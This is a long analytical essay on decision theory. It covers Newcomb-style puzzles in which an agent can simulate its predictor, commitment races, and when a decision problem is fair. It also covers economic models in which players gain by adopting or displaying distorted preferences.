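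The agent that reasons in ZFC gets the million only if N is large enough for it to find its proof. Otherwise it takes both boxes by default. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, removes this condition by replacing the limited search with a halting oracle and giving the other side a more powerful oracle. The agent again takes one box when it has the stronger axioms, and both boxes when it has the greater power of deduction.

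Arguably, the PA agent is right to take both boxes. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no assurance that the predictor's conclusions are true, and an inconsistent predictor might prove anything. Slepnev's model has the same feature. A participant in the discussion who raised this point still found the result worrying. An agent that cannot be sure its predictor's conclusions are true might reasonably prove nothing about what one box would bring, but this agent proves that one box would bring $0 and does not prove that it would bring $1,000,000.

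Another reader thought the predictor had an unfair advantage, because it has grounds to trust the agent's reasoning but the agent has none to trust the predictor's. Giving the agent an axiom that the predictor's reasoning can be trusted would not help. If two systems could each prove the other consistent, each could also prove itself consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.

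### Why being updateless about observations is not enough

An updateless agent is supposed to be able to ignore inconvenient knowledge. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent and it saw the million, it would still leave the $1,000 behind, because the policy of doing so gets the box filled. Most versions of updateless decision theory treat calculating that the box is full very differently from seeing that it is, although the two seem much alike.

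The agent chooses its policy before it sees any inputs, but its calculations can still affect the choice because it makes them while comparing policies. In the formula for UDT1.1 given above, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows policy f. An agent that can simulate the predictor will work out M so accurately that it assigns probability 1 to the same box contents under every policy, so taking both boxes comes out ahead. Dai noticed in 2009 that the agent might do better with a less accurate estimate of M, but that the theory treats the method of estimating M as given. The agent therefore optimises its policy but not how much it calculates while choosing one.

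One reader asked why the agent could not decline to simulate the predictor, given that it knew simulating would lose it money. Slepnev agreed that this would solve the puzzle, but wanted a general theory that would reach that answer by itself. Slepnev wrote that the existing versions "have no concept of 'stop thinking'". When an agent in these versions looks for a proof that taking one box leads to a full box, it does not know that the search will use only a small part of its computing power. It therefore cannot prove that the predictor will be able to follow what it does.

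Another suggestion was that the agent might prove that any very long proof leads to a payoff of only $1,000, and so prefer a shorter one. The reply was that the agent could prove this, but the theory gives it no way to respond. Finding the long proof does no harm. The agent loses because it acts on the proof, and it could succeed by ignoring it.

A logically updateless agent would do this, since it would keep using the probabilities it had before simulating the predictor. Dai returned to the puzzle thirteen years later and called this the seemingly obvious lesson, but said that nobody yet knew how to build such an agent without causing other problems. One partial remedy, called policy selection, is to make the agent choose its policy after only a little thought.

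### The stupid winner

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no stake in the outcome, but in the companion puzzle, the "stupid winner paradox", the weaker side has something to gain. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version by Slepnev in which a human plays the split-10 demand game against a machine that follows updateless decision theory and can fully simulate the human.

The human does not know how the machine works, but has heard that it predicts very well. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the machine to foresee this and write 1, since anything higher would leave the machine with nothing. The machine does write 1. Two superintelligences playing each other would presumably settle on 5 each, so the human does better against the machine than another superintelligence would. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent's greater power to predict should harm it.

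Demanding 9 can be the human's better choice even if the machine predicts imperfectly. Suppose the machine foresees the human's number with probability p and otherwise writes 5. Demanding 9 then earns the human 9p on average, while demanding 5 always earns 5, so demanding 9 is better if p is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong discussion from 2015, analyses a smaller game in which the players divide 3 and each writes 1 or 2. In that game, the human should demand 2 if the machine predicts correctly more than half the time.

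Several people in that discussion did not find this paradoxical. A player who openly wrote 9 and left the room would get the same result, as would Schelling's buyer after making the bet. The human has made no bet, but the machine can predict that the human will write 9, so it has no reason to demand more than 1. One participant compared this to playing Chicken with God, who would have to swerve because he would foresee that the other driver would go straight.

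Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less. Dai replied that using less may not be so simple. The opponent cannot check whether a powerful agent has refrained from simulating it, so it may not believe that the agent has. Similar agents may also reason alike and all hold back together. An agent that clearly lacks the power to simulate its opponent avoids both problems.

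Game theory gives some support to Dai's side. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. In one example, the simulator chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The first number in each pair is the simulator's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
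| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the simulator does, so it chooses Left, and the simulator chooses Down and gets 2. If the simulator is sure to simulate, it will answer Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, and Right with Up, which gives the column player 2. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the simulator gets 1 instead of 2.

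The simulator can choose not to simulate. When simulating costs nothing, the outcome in which it gets 2 is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Simulating would help if the column player ever chose Right by mistake, so the simulator has a slight reason to do it. If someone pays the simulator even a little to simulate, it always will, and the better outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The same happens in Chicken, where the only equilibrium left is the one in which the simulated driver goes straight. With the payoffs used earlier, the simulator then gets 1, its worst result in any equilibrium of the original game.

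Simulation sometimes helps the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it can only help in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can help both sides when the obstacle is lack of trust. In their main example, Alice could let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings, for a profit of $25,000 each, but the company might instruct the AI to steal everything. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to test the AI's code, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. The stupid winner profits because the two players disagree over how to divide the gains, and whoever adapts to the other's demand gets the smaller share.

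### Learning to be predictable

The agents considered so far know from the start how their predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who studies the mathematics of learning agents, thinks much of decision theory goes wrong by assuming this, because an agent has to learn what it knows, usually over many rounds. Kosoy set out this view in the comments on Finnveden's LessWrong post *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), and a long exchange with Abram Demski followed.

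Kosoy argued that any standard reinforcement learner (a program that learns from reward which actions to take) will learn to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because doing so earns more money. Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent. An agent that had settled on two boxes might be drawn to the idea that its choice controls the prediction, while one that had settled on one box might be drawn to the idea that its choice does not. The agent might end up taking two boxes, or it might never settle.

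Kosoy answered that the agent's choice depends on how the predictor learns. If the predictor goes by the agent's past choices, a powerful agent can model it completely. The agent will see that taking one box for long enough causes the predictor to fill that box, so it will take one box. If the predictor looks only at the agent's source code, the agent will come to take both boxes.

Demski then supposed that the rounds are so far apart that the agent hardly cares about the next one. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and loses about $1,000,000 in the next round. It is therefore worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy thought such an agent should take both boxes, since it prefers a small gain now to a large one later.

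Demski did not think impatience was the real issue. If both sides could think for a while before the first round, even a slow predictor might judge the agent correctly from the start, and an agent disposed to one-box would then do better in that round. Caring about the future also can't help an agent that expects no more such problems. It will take both boxes in the last round, the predictor will foresee this, and the same reasoning may then apply to earlier rounds too.

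Kosoy questioned whether a predictor could be both much weaker than the agent and reliable in the first round, since a stronger agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski agreed that it could, but saw no reason it would want to. Kosoy also asked how the agent could know that the predictor was reliable. If the agent had learned this by meeting many predictors one after another, it would also have learned that taking one box gets the box filled.

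Demski's answer was that a decision takes time, and the agent can make it early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. To learn when to do this, the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems chosen at random, treating each as a separate game. It might then notice that deciding early works better in some of them. If it noticed too late, it would probably do best to take both boxes.

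Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and proposed a model of it. The agent repeatedly plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a predictor that cooperates if it predicts that the agent will cooperate. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state, including any random numbers the agent will use, and tries to simulate the agent. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computing power than the predictor has. In that case the agent is unpredictable, and the predictor might, for instance, defect by default.

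The agent in this model learns by testing incomplete hypotheses, which describe only part of how the world behaves, and it is guided by the payoff each one guarantees. One such hypothesis, "if I run no expensive programs and cooperate, the predictor will cooperate", is true and guarantees the payoff of mutual cooperation. If the predictor cannot be exploited, the agent can get nothing better, so it learns to cooperate and not to run expensive programs. The agent may also learn exactly how the predictor's choice depends on the agent's state. But that hypothesis does not specify which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff of mutual defection and does not change what the agent does.

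This gives the agent something like the missing concept of when to stop thinking, because running a program becomes an action with consequences. The agent must be able to consider the possibility that its private calculations affect the outside world, which Kosoy acknowledged is a drawback. Kosoy also doubted that every puzzle with a weak predictor is a fair test, since a weak enough predictor just gives a fixed answer. In 2019, Kosoy thought that an agent using incomplete hypotheses could handle counterfactual mugging only if it could precommit. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, basically solves both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging.

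Kosoy's agent succeeds because its predictor rewards it for being predictable, but the human in the split-10 game doesn't reward predictability. A machine that chooses not to simulate the human and writes 5 gets nothing if the human has already decided on 9. Choosing not to simulate, like a driver putting on a blindfold, helps only if the other side learns of it before committing.

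## What a thing is and what it does: predictors and general agents

In the exchange under Finnveden's post, Kosoy illustrated doubts about weak predictors with a half-joking example. It was a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma whose only instruction is to defect, that is, to betray the other player. A comment in the code, which the computer ignores, says that the program defects only because it knows its opponent will. If a predictor can be as weak as one likes, this program counts as one, and it would be absurd to fault an agent for failing to win its cooperation.

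Nesov was inclined to agree, but thought weak predictors were a clue to commitment races. A weak predictor, a program that always defects (known as DefectBot) and a more general agent will make different commitments, and Nesov asked how a commitment relates to the nature of whatever makes it. If an agent can manipulate a predictor, for instance by computing the prediction and doing the opposite, the predictor might start choosing its predictions for their effect on the agent. Nesov thought it would then have become another agent with its own aims, even if those aims were "predictory". Nesov suggested that a true predictor may only be able to give up, and read the empty box in "agent simulates predictor" this way. Giving up works as a precommitment, and it suits a predictor better than a general agent.

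The two sides are still in a commitment race, but the predictor remains a predictor because it makes only one kind of commitment. Nesov argues more generally that a special-purpose thing's commitment lies in "what it is rather than what it does", while a general agent has committed only to its preference and so loses its knowledge when it tries to out-commit others.

Nesov qualified the argument with "maybe" and "possibly", and the step about giving up needs the qualification, because being a predictor doesn't settle what to do when prediction fails. In Kosoy's model, the predictor defects if it cannot simulate the agent, but this is only an example of what it might do. A predictor that filled the box whenever it couldn't predict the agent would still be a predictor, and an agent too complex for it could take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Drescher's original predictor doesn't give up, since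 it correctly works out that the agent will take both boxes. So an empty box can result from a correct prediction or from a default that somebody chose.

### Six things and what they are committed to

Nesov doesn't define special-purpose things or general agents, but we can define both. We identify a special-purpose thing by a condition on its policy, and if it stops meeting that condition, it stops being that kind of thing. We identify a general agent by its preference, which is how it ranks outcomes. It can follow any policy, and replace it with any other, as long as it does so because it expects an outcome it ranks higher.

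Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a pocket calculator, a simple special-purpose device, to criticise causal decision theory, which involves imagining that an agent's action changes while its way of deciding stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator, given 6288 + 1048, shows 3159 although the sum is still 7336. A calculator that did this would no longer be adding, so the result would not reflect a different choice about how to add.

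The condition can fix more or less of the policy. For DefectBot, it fixes the output for every input. For a predictor, it fixes only how the output relates to the target, the agent being predicted. The output must be the best estimate of the target's choice that the predictor can make with its computing power.

| Thing | What stays fixed | What can change its output |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Its physical properties | Physical force, but nothing it could learn |
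| DefectBot | It defects on every input | Nothing |
| Kosoy's joke predictor | It defects on every input | Nothing |
| Weak predictor | Its output is its best estimate of the target's choice | A different target, or more computing power |
| Thermostat | It heats when the room is colder than the setting | The room's temperature, or the setting |
| Human bargainer | What the person wants, and some habits | Anything the person learns about how to get it |

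The joke predictor is a DefectBot, since it differs from DefectBot only in its comment. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma every best-responder defects, so the "prediction" in the comment comes true against all of them, which might make the program look like a real predictor. But it also defects against a program that always cooperates, whereas a predictor that cooperates with those it expects to cooperate would cooperate.

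The thermostat is harder to classify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the simplest artefact that we can sensibly describe in terms of beliefs and goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains that it is a borderline case because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature is too low, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature near the setting.

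*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) suggests deciding whether something is an agent by whether it would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat is therefore committed to its rule and not to the temperature. People usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have different consequences, so the method reliably classifies them as agents. But a person with the stubborn character that helps in bargaining may refuse a bad offer even when refusing has become pointless, and in that respect is more like the thermostat.

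### Is the weak predictor a rock?

By these definitions, the weak predictor is not a rock, because a different target can change its output. Nesov had earlier taken the opposite view. In November 2010 Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, listed five open problems of decision theory in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), including "agent simulates predictor" and the stupid winner paradox. Nesov replied that the first of these two "basically says that the predictor is a rock". He argued that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision, and that the problem stipulates that this rock predicts two boxes instead of one. He likewise called the human who demands 9 in the stupid winner paradox a "$9 rock", and saw nothing surprising in the result.

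Slepnev objected that a human can win where an updateless agent loses. Nesov thought this comparison was a mistake and called the mistake "explicit dependency bias". The human and the updateless agent face separate decision problems, and the description of each problem already fixes its outcome, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two decides better. What matters is what an agent should do in the problem it actually faces.

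Drescher, who also replied, accepted that the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision in updateless decision theory's sense of "depend", but questioned whether that was the right sense for making decisions. He didn't think the theory's own conclusion was reason enough to believe it was. Nesov answered that the arguments behind the theory might still prove strong enough to settle the case.

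Thirteen years later, in 2023, Wei Dai replied to Nesov that neither the predictor nor the human is a rock, because each reaches its answer by reasoning about the more powerful side. Nesov replied that they now preferred a version in which the agent may simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and if it does, it doesn't have to use the result in any particular way. In this version, each side's behaviour affects what the other learns about it, and an agent can take this into account when choosing how to behave.

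Dai was comparing different agents, while Nesov was comparing the choices open to a single agent. In LaVictoire's model, the same ZFC predictor fills the box for the one-line program "take one box" and leaves it empty for the powerful PA agent. Its output therefore depends on which agent it faces, which supports Dai. But the powerful agent can prove that the box is empty before it chooses, and its choice can't change that, which was Nesov's point. The program works as a predictor for someone deciding which agent to build, but an agent that has already run the simulation might as well be facing a rock. In Nesov's later version, the agent can still decide whether to find out what is in the box, which puts it in something like the builder's position.

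### When a decision problem is fair

Kosoy and Nesov both doubted that the puzzle is "fair". In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) calls a class of problems fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms. For example, offering $10 to anyone who chooses X over Y is fair, but offering it only to agents that choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet is unfair.

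The idea is a reply to philosophers who had complained that Newcomb's problem punishes rational behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can design a problem to punish any decision theory. For example, a mind reader might give $1 million only to followers of evidential decision theory. But they argue that Newcomb's problem isn't like this, because its predictor doesn't care "how or why you one-box, so long as you one-box predictably".

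The word "predictably" causes the trouble in "agent simulates predictor". Suppose one agent is a single line of code that takes one box, and it gets $1,000,000. A second agent simulates the predictor, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. These two act differently, so their different payoffs aren't evidence that the problem is unfair. A third agent calculates for as long as the second and then takes one box, but the predictor has no quick way to establish that it will. If the predictor leaves the box empty when in doubt, the third agent gets nothing for the same act that earned the first $1,000,000. The payoff then depends on how the agent reached its choice, so the problem is unfair by Yudkowsky's definition.

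This verdict assumes that calculating is not something the agent does. In Kosoy's model, running a program that needs a lot of computation is an action with its own consequences. The one-line program and the slow one-boxer then behave differently, so the problem can count as fair. Its fairness therefore depends on whether an agent's thinking is part of what it does or part of what it is.

The definition also lets in some problems that seem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, an agent that follows their theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on the action, but Fiona always loses, while other agents might win. A fair comparison would be with a rival who has to act differently from a copy of itself. But Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem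 for another.

Nesov and Dai had already disagreed about something similar in April 2010, in emails that Dai later posted as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Nesov wanted to treat the predictor as a function of the agent's strategy rather than its source code, which amounts to asking for a fair problem. Dai doubted that this was possible in general and offered two more variants of Newcomb's problem that early updateless theory handles badly.

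Dai has since suggested a looser test, under which a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem. Drescher's puzzle, "Agent simulates predictor", passes because it is a simplified form of bargaining between unequal reasoners. Slepnev has defined three classes of fair problems for updateless theory and thinks the puzzle fits none of them. A compromise is to repeat the puzzle many times against a predictor that learns from earlier rounds, so that its predictions depend on the agent's record rather than its code. Demski told Kosoy that they would be content to give up the purely logical version as a test of decision theories and keep repeated versions like this one.

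The $9 rock raises the same issue more sharply. The LessWrong post *ldt and everything else can be irrational* considers agents that use logical decision theory, a family that includes the updateless and functional theories. In the split-10 demand game, such an agent will write 1 against a rock with "9" painted on it, so the rock gets 9. Against a copy of itself, the agent can expect at most 5. The post concludes that the rock does better. But the agent yields only to a natural rock. If its opponent turns itself into a $9 rock, or builds a robot that always demands 9, the agent refuses and both get nothing.

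Critics of the post replied that this game is unfair, because the payoff depends on how a player came to demand 9. The post's defender thought that if playing against the theory's own followers is unfair, calling the theory best for fair problems meant little. It would be like calling a hare the best racer in a race for tortoises only, because it can beat all the tortoises. Another critic pointed out that a rock gains nothing by "winning", and that something without preferences can't be more or less rational. In Nesov's terms, the rock has a commitment but no preference that the commitment serves.

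### Writing behaviour as preference

We can easily assign a preference even to the rock. For any policy π, let U(h) be 1 if every action in the history h agrees with π, and 0 otherwise. Following π then gives the highest possible U. Under this definition, DefectBot is an agent that prefers only to defect, and the calculator is an agent that prefers correct sums. A general agent committed only to its preference and a special-purpose thing committed to its behaviour would then seem to be the same thing under two descriptions.

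Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that everything counts as a perfect maximiser of a utility that never varies, because every action is then equally good. They add that this description makes no false predictions only because it makes no real predictions. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince everyone who sees it that it is a rock. They argue that a system's behaviour alone is not enough to separate meaningful goals from silly ones, so an observer has to add some further principle, which they call part of a reference frame.

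We can also translate a preference into a disposition to behave, but only by adding a prior and a method of deciding. A causal reasoner and an updateless reasoner can both want only money, yet the causal reasoner takes both of Newcomb's boxes and the updateless one takes just one. If an agent's prior and method of deciding are also part of what it is, a general agent is committed to more than Nesov allows.

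Predictors make it even harder to separate what an agent is from what it does, because they respond to what kind of agent they face. Under functional decision theory, an agent supposes that its decision procedure, a mathematical function, gives a different output from the one it really gives. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't make the more ordinary supposition that it is the kind of agent that chooses a particular option in the problem it faces. Considering what to do would then be a way of considering what kind of agent to be, for general agents as well as for predictors.

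One way to restore the distinction is to ask which description is simpler. Orseau and colleagues describe a device by its rule from inputs to outputs and an agent by what it optimises, then use Bayes' rule to calculate which description better explains the behaviour. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The triangle can face six kinds of cell after any of four moves, so a device needs a response for each of 24 situations. With four possible responses, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible devices, compared with four possible goals. If the triangle keeps heading efficiently for the red balloon, "it wants the red balloon" is a much simpler explanation than a full list of responses. Describing a device as maximising U(h) is no simpler than stating its rule, because that utility contains a complete copy of the rule.

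Economy of description is a less helpful test of agency for the games in this debate. Kenton and colleagues object that when a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour is already as short as any description of it could be. Newcomb's problem and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma both involve such a choice. They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might pass for an agent trying to stop the water.

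### Changing the consequences

The test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the thermostat works better here. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, whereas a profit-maximising firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

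The U(h) trick does not defeat this test. Let c stand for the way actions lead to outcomes. A general agent follows whichever policy has the highest expected utility given c, so its policy changes when it learns that c has changed. But U(h) rewards the actions themselves, whatever they lead to, so the same policy maximizes it for every c. For example, we can describe DefectBot as an agent that loves defecting, but it will keep defecting even when defecting starts to have different results.

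The test also separates a predictor from a schemer that wants to predict well. Suppose the target hears the prediction before it acts. It takes one box 60 percent of the time if it hears "one box" or no prediction at all, but it takes both boxes 90 percent of the time if it hears "both boxes". A predictor that reports what the target would most likely do without hearing a prediction says "one box" and is right 60 percent of the time. A schemer says "both boxes" and is right 90 percent of the time. If the target can no longer hear the prediction, the schemer switches to "one box" and the predictor's answer stays the same.

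This clarifies Nesov's remark about scheming. A schemer might leave the box empty to teach powerful agents not to simulate it, while a predictor might do so because it expects the agents to take both boxes. The empty box looks the same in both cases, but the schemer would start filling it if teaching that lesson no longer benefited it.

It also explains why a special-purpose thing counts as committed in a race. A threat works by changing the consequences of an act, so a best-responder yields to it. A predictor's output doesn't depend on consequences, so an agent gains nothing by vowing to take revenge for an empty box, though it might gain something by threatening the predictor's owner. An agent can still influence the predictor by becoming easier to predict, as Kosoy's learning agent does when it avoids programs that need a lot of computation. The predictor's output then changes because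 what it is predicting has changed.

The distinction between general agents and special-purpose systems is therefore a matter of degree. A person who will not lie, whatever there is to gain, is a general agent in most respects and a special-purpose system in that one. How we classify a system also depends on what we count as a change of policy. Abel and colleagues point out that a rule can seem adaptive because it gives different outputs for different inputs, or fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. A weak predictor adapts to its target in the first sense while following one rule throughout. An updateless agent also follows one rule once it has settled on its policy, however flexibly it chose that rule.

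Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat that has already been built does not adapt if its heater cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, and think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. The same applies to the two kinds of $9 rock. A natural one would show 9 whatever the consequences, but a bargainer who painted the 9 on a rock to get a better deal would have painted a different number, or none, if they had not expected 9 to work. One reply to the post about the rock similarly argues that if some agent sent the rock, that agent is the real opponent.

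## Preferences chosen as a strategy

Nesov's general agent is committed only to its preference and not to any particular behaviour, which suggests it might stay out of commitment races altogether. Economists have studied games where this fails, because a player can gain by acting on a preference other than its own, or by hiring someone who will act on a different preference.

### Managers with the wrong goal

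John Vickers published a model of this kind in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) works out a version with two firms that sell the same product. Each firm has an owner, who cares only about profit, and a manager, who decides how much to produce. The owners simultaneously choose their managers' contracts. The managers then learn each other's contracts and choose their quantities.

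A contract rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If profit has weight α, the manager maximises

α × (price − cost) × quantity + (1 − α) × price × quantity = (price − α × cost) × quantity.

The manager therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is only α times the real one. Suppose the price is 12 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, and each unit really costs 3 to make. If the two managers act as if the unit cost were k₁ and k₂ respectively, the first firm produces (12 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3 units, and the second produces (12 − 2k₂ + k₁)/3.

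| Costs the managers act on | Outputs | Price | Owners' real profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 and 9 |
| 0.75 and 3 | 4.5 and 2.25 | 5.25 | 10.13 and 5.06 |
| 1.2 and 3 | 4.2 and 2.4 | 5.40 | 10.08 and 5.76 |
| 1.2 and 1.2 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 4.80 | 6.48 and 6.48 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 3.75 and 3.75 | 4.50 | 5.63 and 5.63 |

If only one owner distorts the contract, its best choice is 0.75. The rival's manager sees that the other firm will produce a lot whatever happens, and cuts output from 3 units to 2.25. The owner gets the same profit as if it had publicly committed to making 4.5 units before the rival chose.

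But the rival owner can do this too. Against a manager who acts on 1.2, an owner with an ordinary profit-maximising manager earns 5.76, while one who also chooses 1.2 earns 6.48. Neither owner can improve on 1.2 when the other has chosen it, so both choose it and each earns 6.48 instead of 9. This is a commitment race in which the owners commit to preferences. As in Chicken, wrong guesses make the outcome worse. If each owner picks 0.75, believing that the other has not thought of choosing a manager's preferences strategically, each earns 5.63.

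An owner could instead order its manager to make exactly 3 units. The rival then gains nothing from an aggressive manager, because the first manager can't change its output in response. The rival's best choice is to make 3 units too. If both owners give this order, each earns 9. Fershtman and Judd think owners would probably do this if they knew demand in advance.

If owners don't know what demand will be, fixing output in advance lowers their expected profit. Suppose each unit costs 3 to make, the price will be either 9 − Q or 15 − Q with equal chance, and the rival has fixed its output at 3. An owner who also fixes 3 earns 9 on average. A profit-maximising manager who sees demand before choosing output will make either 1.5 or 4.5 units and earn 11.25 on average. An owner facing a fixed rival will therefore prefer a flexible manager, but a rival's contract can influence what a flexible manager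 does. A contract that rewards sales is a compromise, since the manager still adjusts to demand but seems too aggressive for a rival to pressure into cutting output.

Fershtman and Judd show that competition over preferences can instead benefit the owners when firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and each unit again costs 3. With profit-maximising managers, both firms charge 6 and earn 18. But each owner gains from a manager who is reluctant to sell, because the rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. When both owners choose their contracts this way, the managers act as if the unit cost were about 3.41, and both firms charge about 6.27 and earn about 18.74. In the quantity game, both owners lose because each chooses an aggressive manager to make the rival produce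 less.

The distortion also shrinks with more competitors. With the original demand, managers act on a cost of about 2.2 when ten firms choose quantities and about 2.9 when a hundred do. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini find that the dilemma can disappear even with two firms if the owners have to bargain with their managers over the contracts.

### Preferences that others can see

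A sales contract helps the owner only if the rival's manager knows about it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers learn each other's contracts, since these stay in force for a long time. They also point out that each owner wants its own contract to be public. Others can often tell something about a person's preferences, even though people don't publish them.

In the ultimatum game, a responder known to resent offers below 5 enough to refuse them earns 5, while one that doesn't resent them earns 1. A responder that has bound itself to refuse such offers also earns 5. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari began a line of research on whether preferences like this resentment would spread. In the models, people act on their preferences, but how fast each preference spreads depends on the real payoffs of those who have it.

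Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) prove in *What to Maximize If You Must* that distorted preferences can raise a player's real payoff when everyone can see everyone else's preferences. This holds in almost every game in which players can vary their actions smoothly, and for some amount of almost every kind of distortion, such as spite, altruism, overconfidence or concern for status. A population in which successful preferences spread will therefore not settle on people who maximise their real payoffs.

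This is because a small mistake near the best choice barely lowers the payoff, while other people's reactions to it can matter much more. In the quantity game, suppose one firm acts as if its cost were 2.9 instead of 3. If the rival's output stayed at 3, the firm's profit would fall by only 0.0025. But the rival sees the distortion and produces slightly less, so the firm's profit instead rises by about 0.098. Half of all small distortions provoke an unhelpful reaction, but in those cases the opposite distortion helps.

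Heifetz and colleagues analyze an example with almost the same form as the quantity game. If everyone can see preferences, the population ends up acting on a cost of 1.2, the same cost the two owners chose deliberately. They then suppose that people see each other's preferences in only some encounters. Their formula gives the following results when the firms' products are nearly identical.

| Share of encounters in which preferences are visible | Cost people act on | Real profit of each |
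|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2 | 6.48 |
| Half | 2.05 | 7.85 |
| A tenth | 2.80 | 8.79 |
| None | 3 | 9 |

Everyone does best when nobody can see anyone's preferences, because a distortion that nobody notices doesn't change what others do. In most research on fully private preferences, including a general 2007 treatment by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, people end up behaving as if they maximised their real payoffs.

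Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even if people only rarely see each other's preferences, an outcome may become unstable although anyone who deviated from it alone would lose. For example, in a population that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, newcomers who defect against everyone else but cooperate whenever they recognise each other will do slightly better than the rest. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) shows that this depends on the glimpses being accurate. If what people see is almost uninformative, such outcomes are stable again, however often they see it.

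People might also fake a preference. If faking carries no penalty, others will ignore the preferences they see. Heifetz and colleagues therefore add a penalty that rises with the square of the gap between a person's real and displayed preferences. If a gap of 1 reduces payoff by 1 unit, people in the quantity game really underestimate their costs by about 1.47 and appear to underestimate them by about 1.84. Everyone exaggerates and allows for others' exaggeration, but the real distortion of 1.47 is still most of the 1.8 that would arise if preferences were fully visible. To explain why faking might carry a penalty, they cite the economist Robert Frank's argument about involuntary reactions such as blushing. Someone who could control these reactions would lie more successfully but respond more slowly to real danger.

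The general theorem does not cover games with only a few possible actions, where a slight change of preference may not change anyone's choice. In Chicken, a driver who gets −10 from a crash would have to value it at more than 1 for going straight to be its best move whatever the opponent did. A driver with that preference gains if its opponent can see it, but the distortion required is large, and two such drivers will crash.

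### Imitating the stubborn

An agent that cannot change its preference may still profit if others think it might be unable to give way. Economists use the term "behavioural type" for a player that follows a fixed rule regardless of its interests. Even when very rare, such players can change how everyone else behaves, because flexible players have a reason to imitate them.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies two players who know how many rounds they will play. Suppose each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. Two players who are known to be self-interested will defect in the last round and, by the same backward reasoning as in the centipede game, in every earlier round.

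Now suppose Column thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, a rule that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move. If Row departs from the rule, Column will know that Row is flexible, and both will defect from then on. A flexible Row therefore keeps following the rule as long as there is enough future cooperation to lose. With n rounds left, Column can earn at least 0.01 × n − 1 on average by cooperating until Row first defects, so cooperating is worthwhile in a long game even if Row is probably flexible.

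Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, regardless of the game's length. With these payoffs, and leaving aside equilibria that are needlessly bad for both players, defection can occur only in about the last 700 rounds, whether the game has a thousand rounds or a million. The real number is probably much lower. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, the formula for the limit would allow defection in the last 10 rounds, but Column would defect only in the last one.

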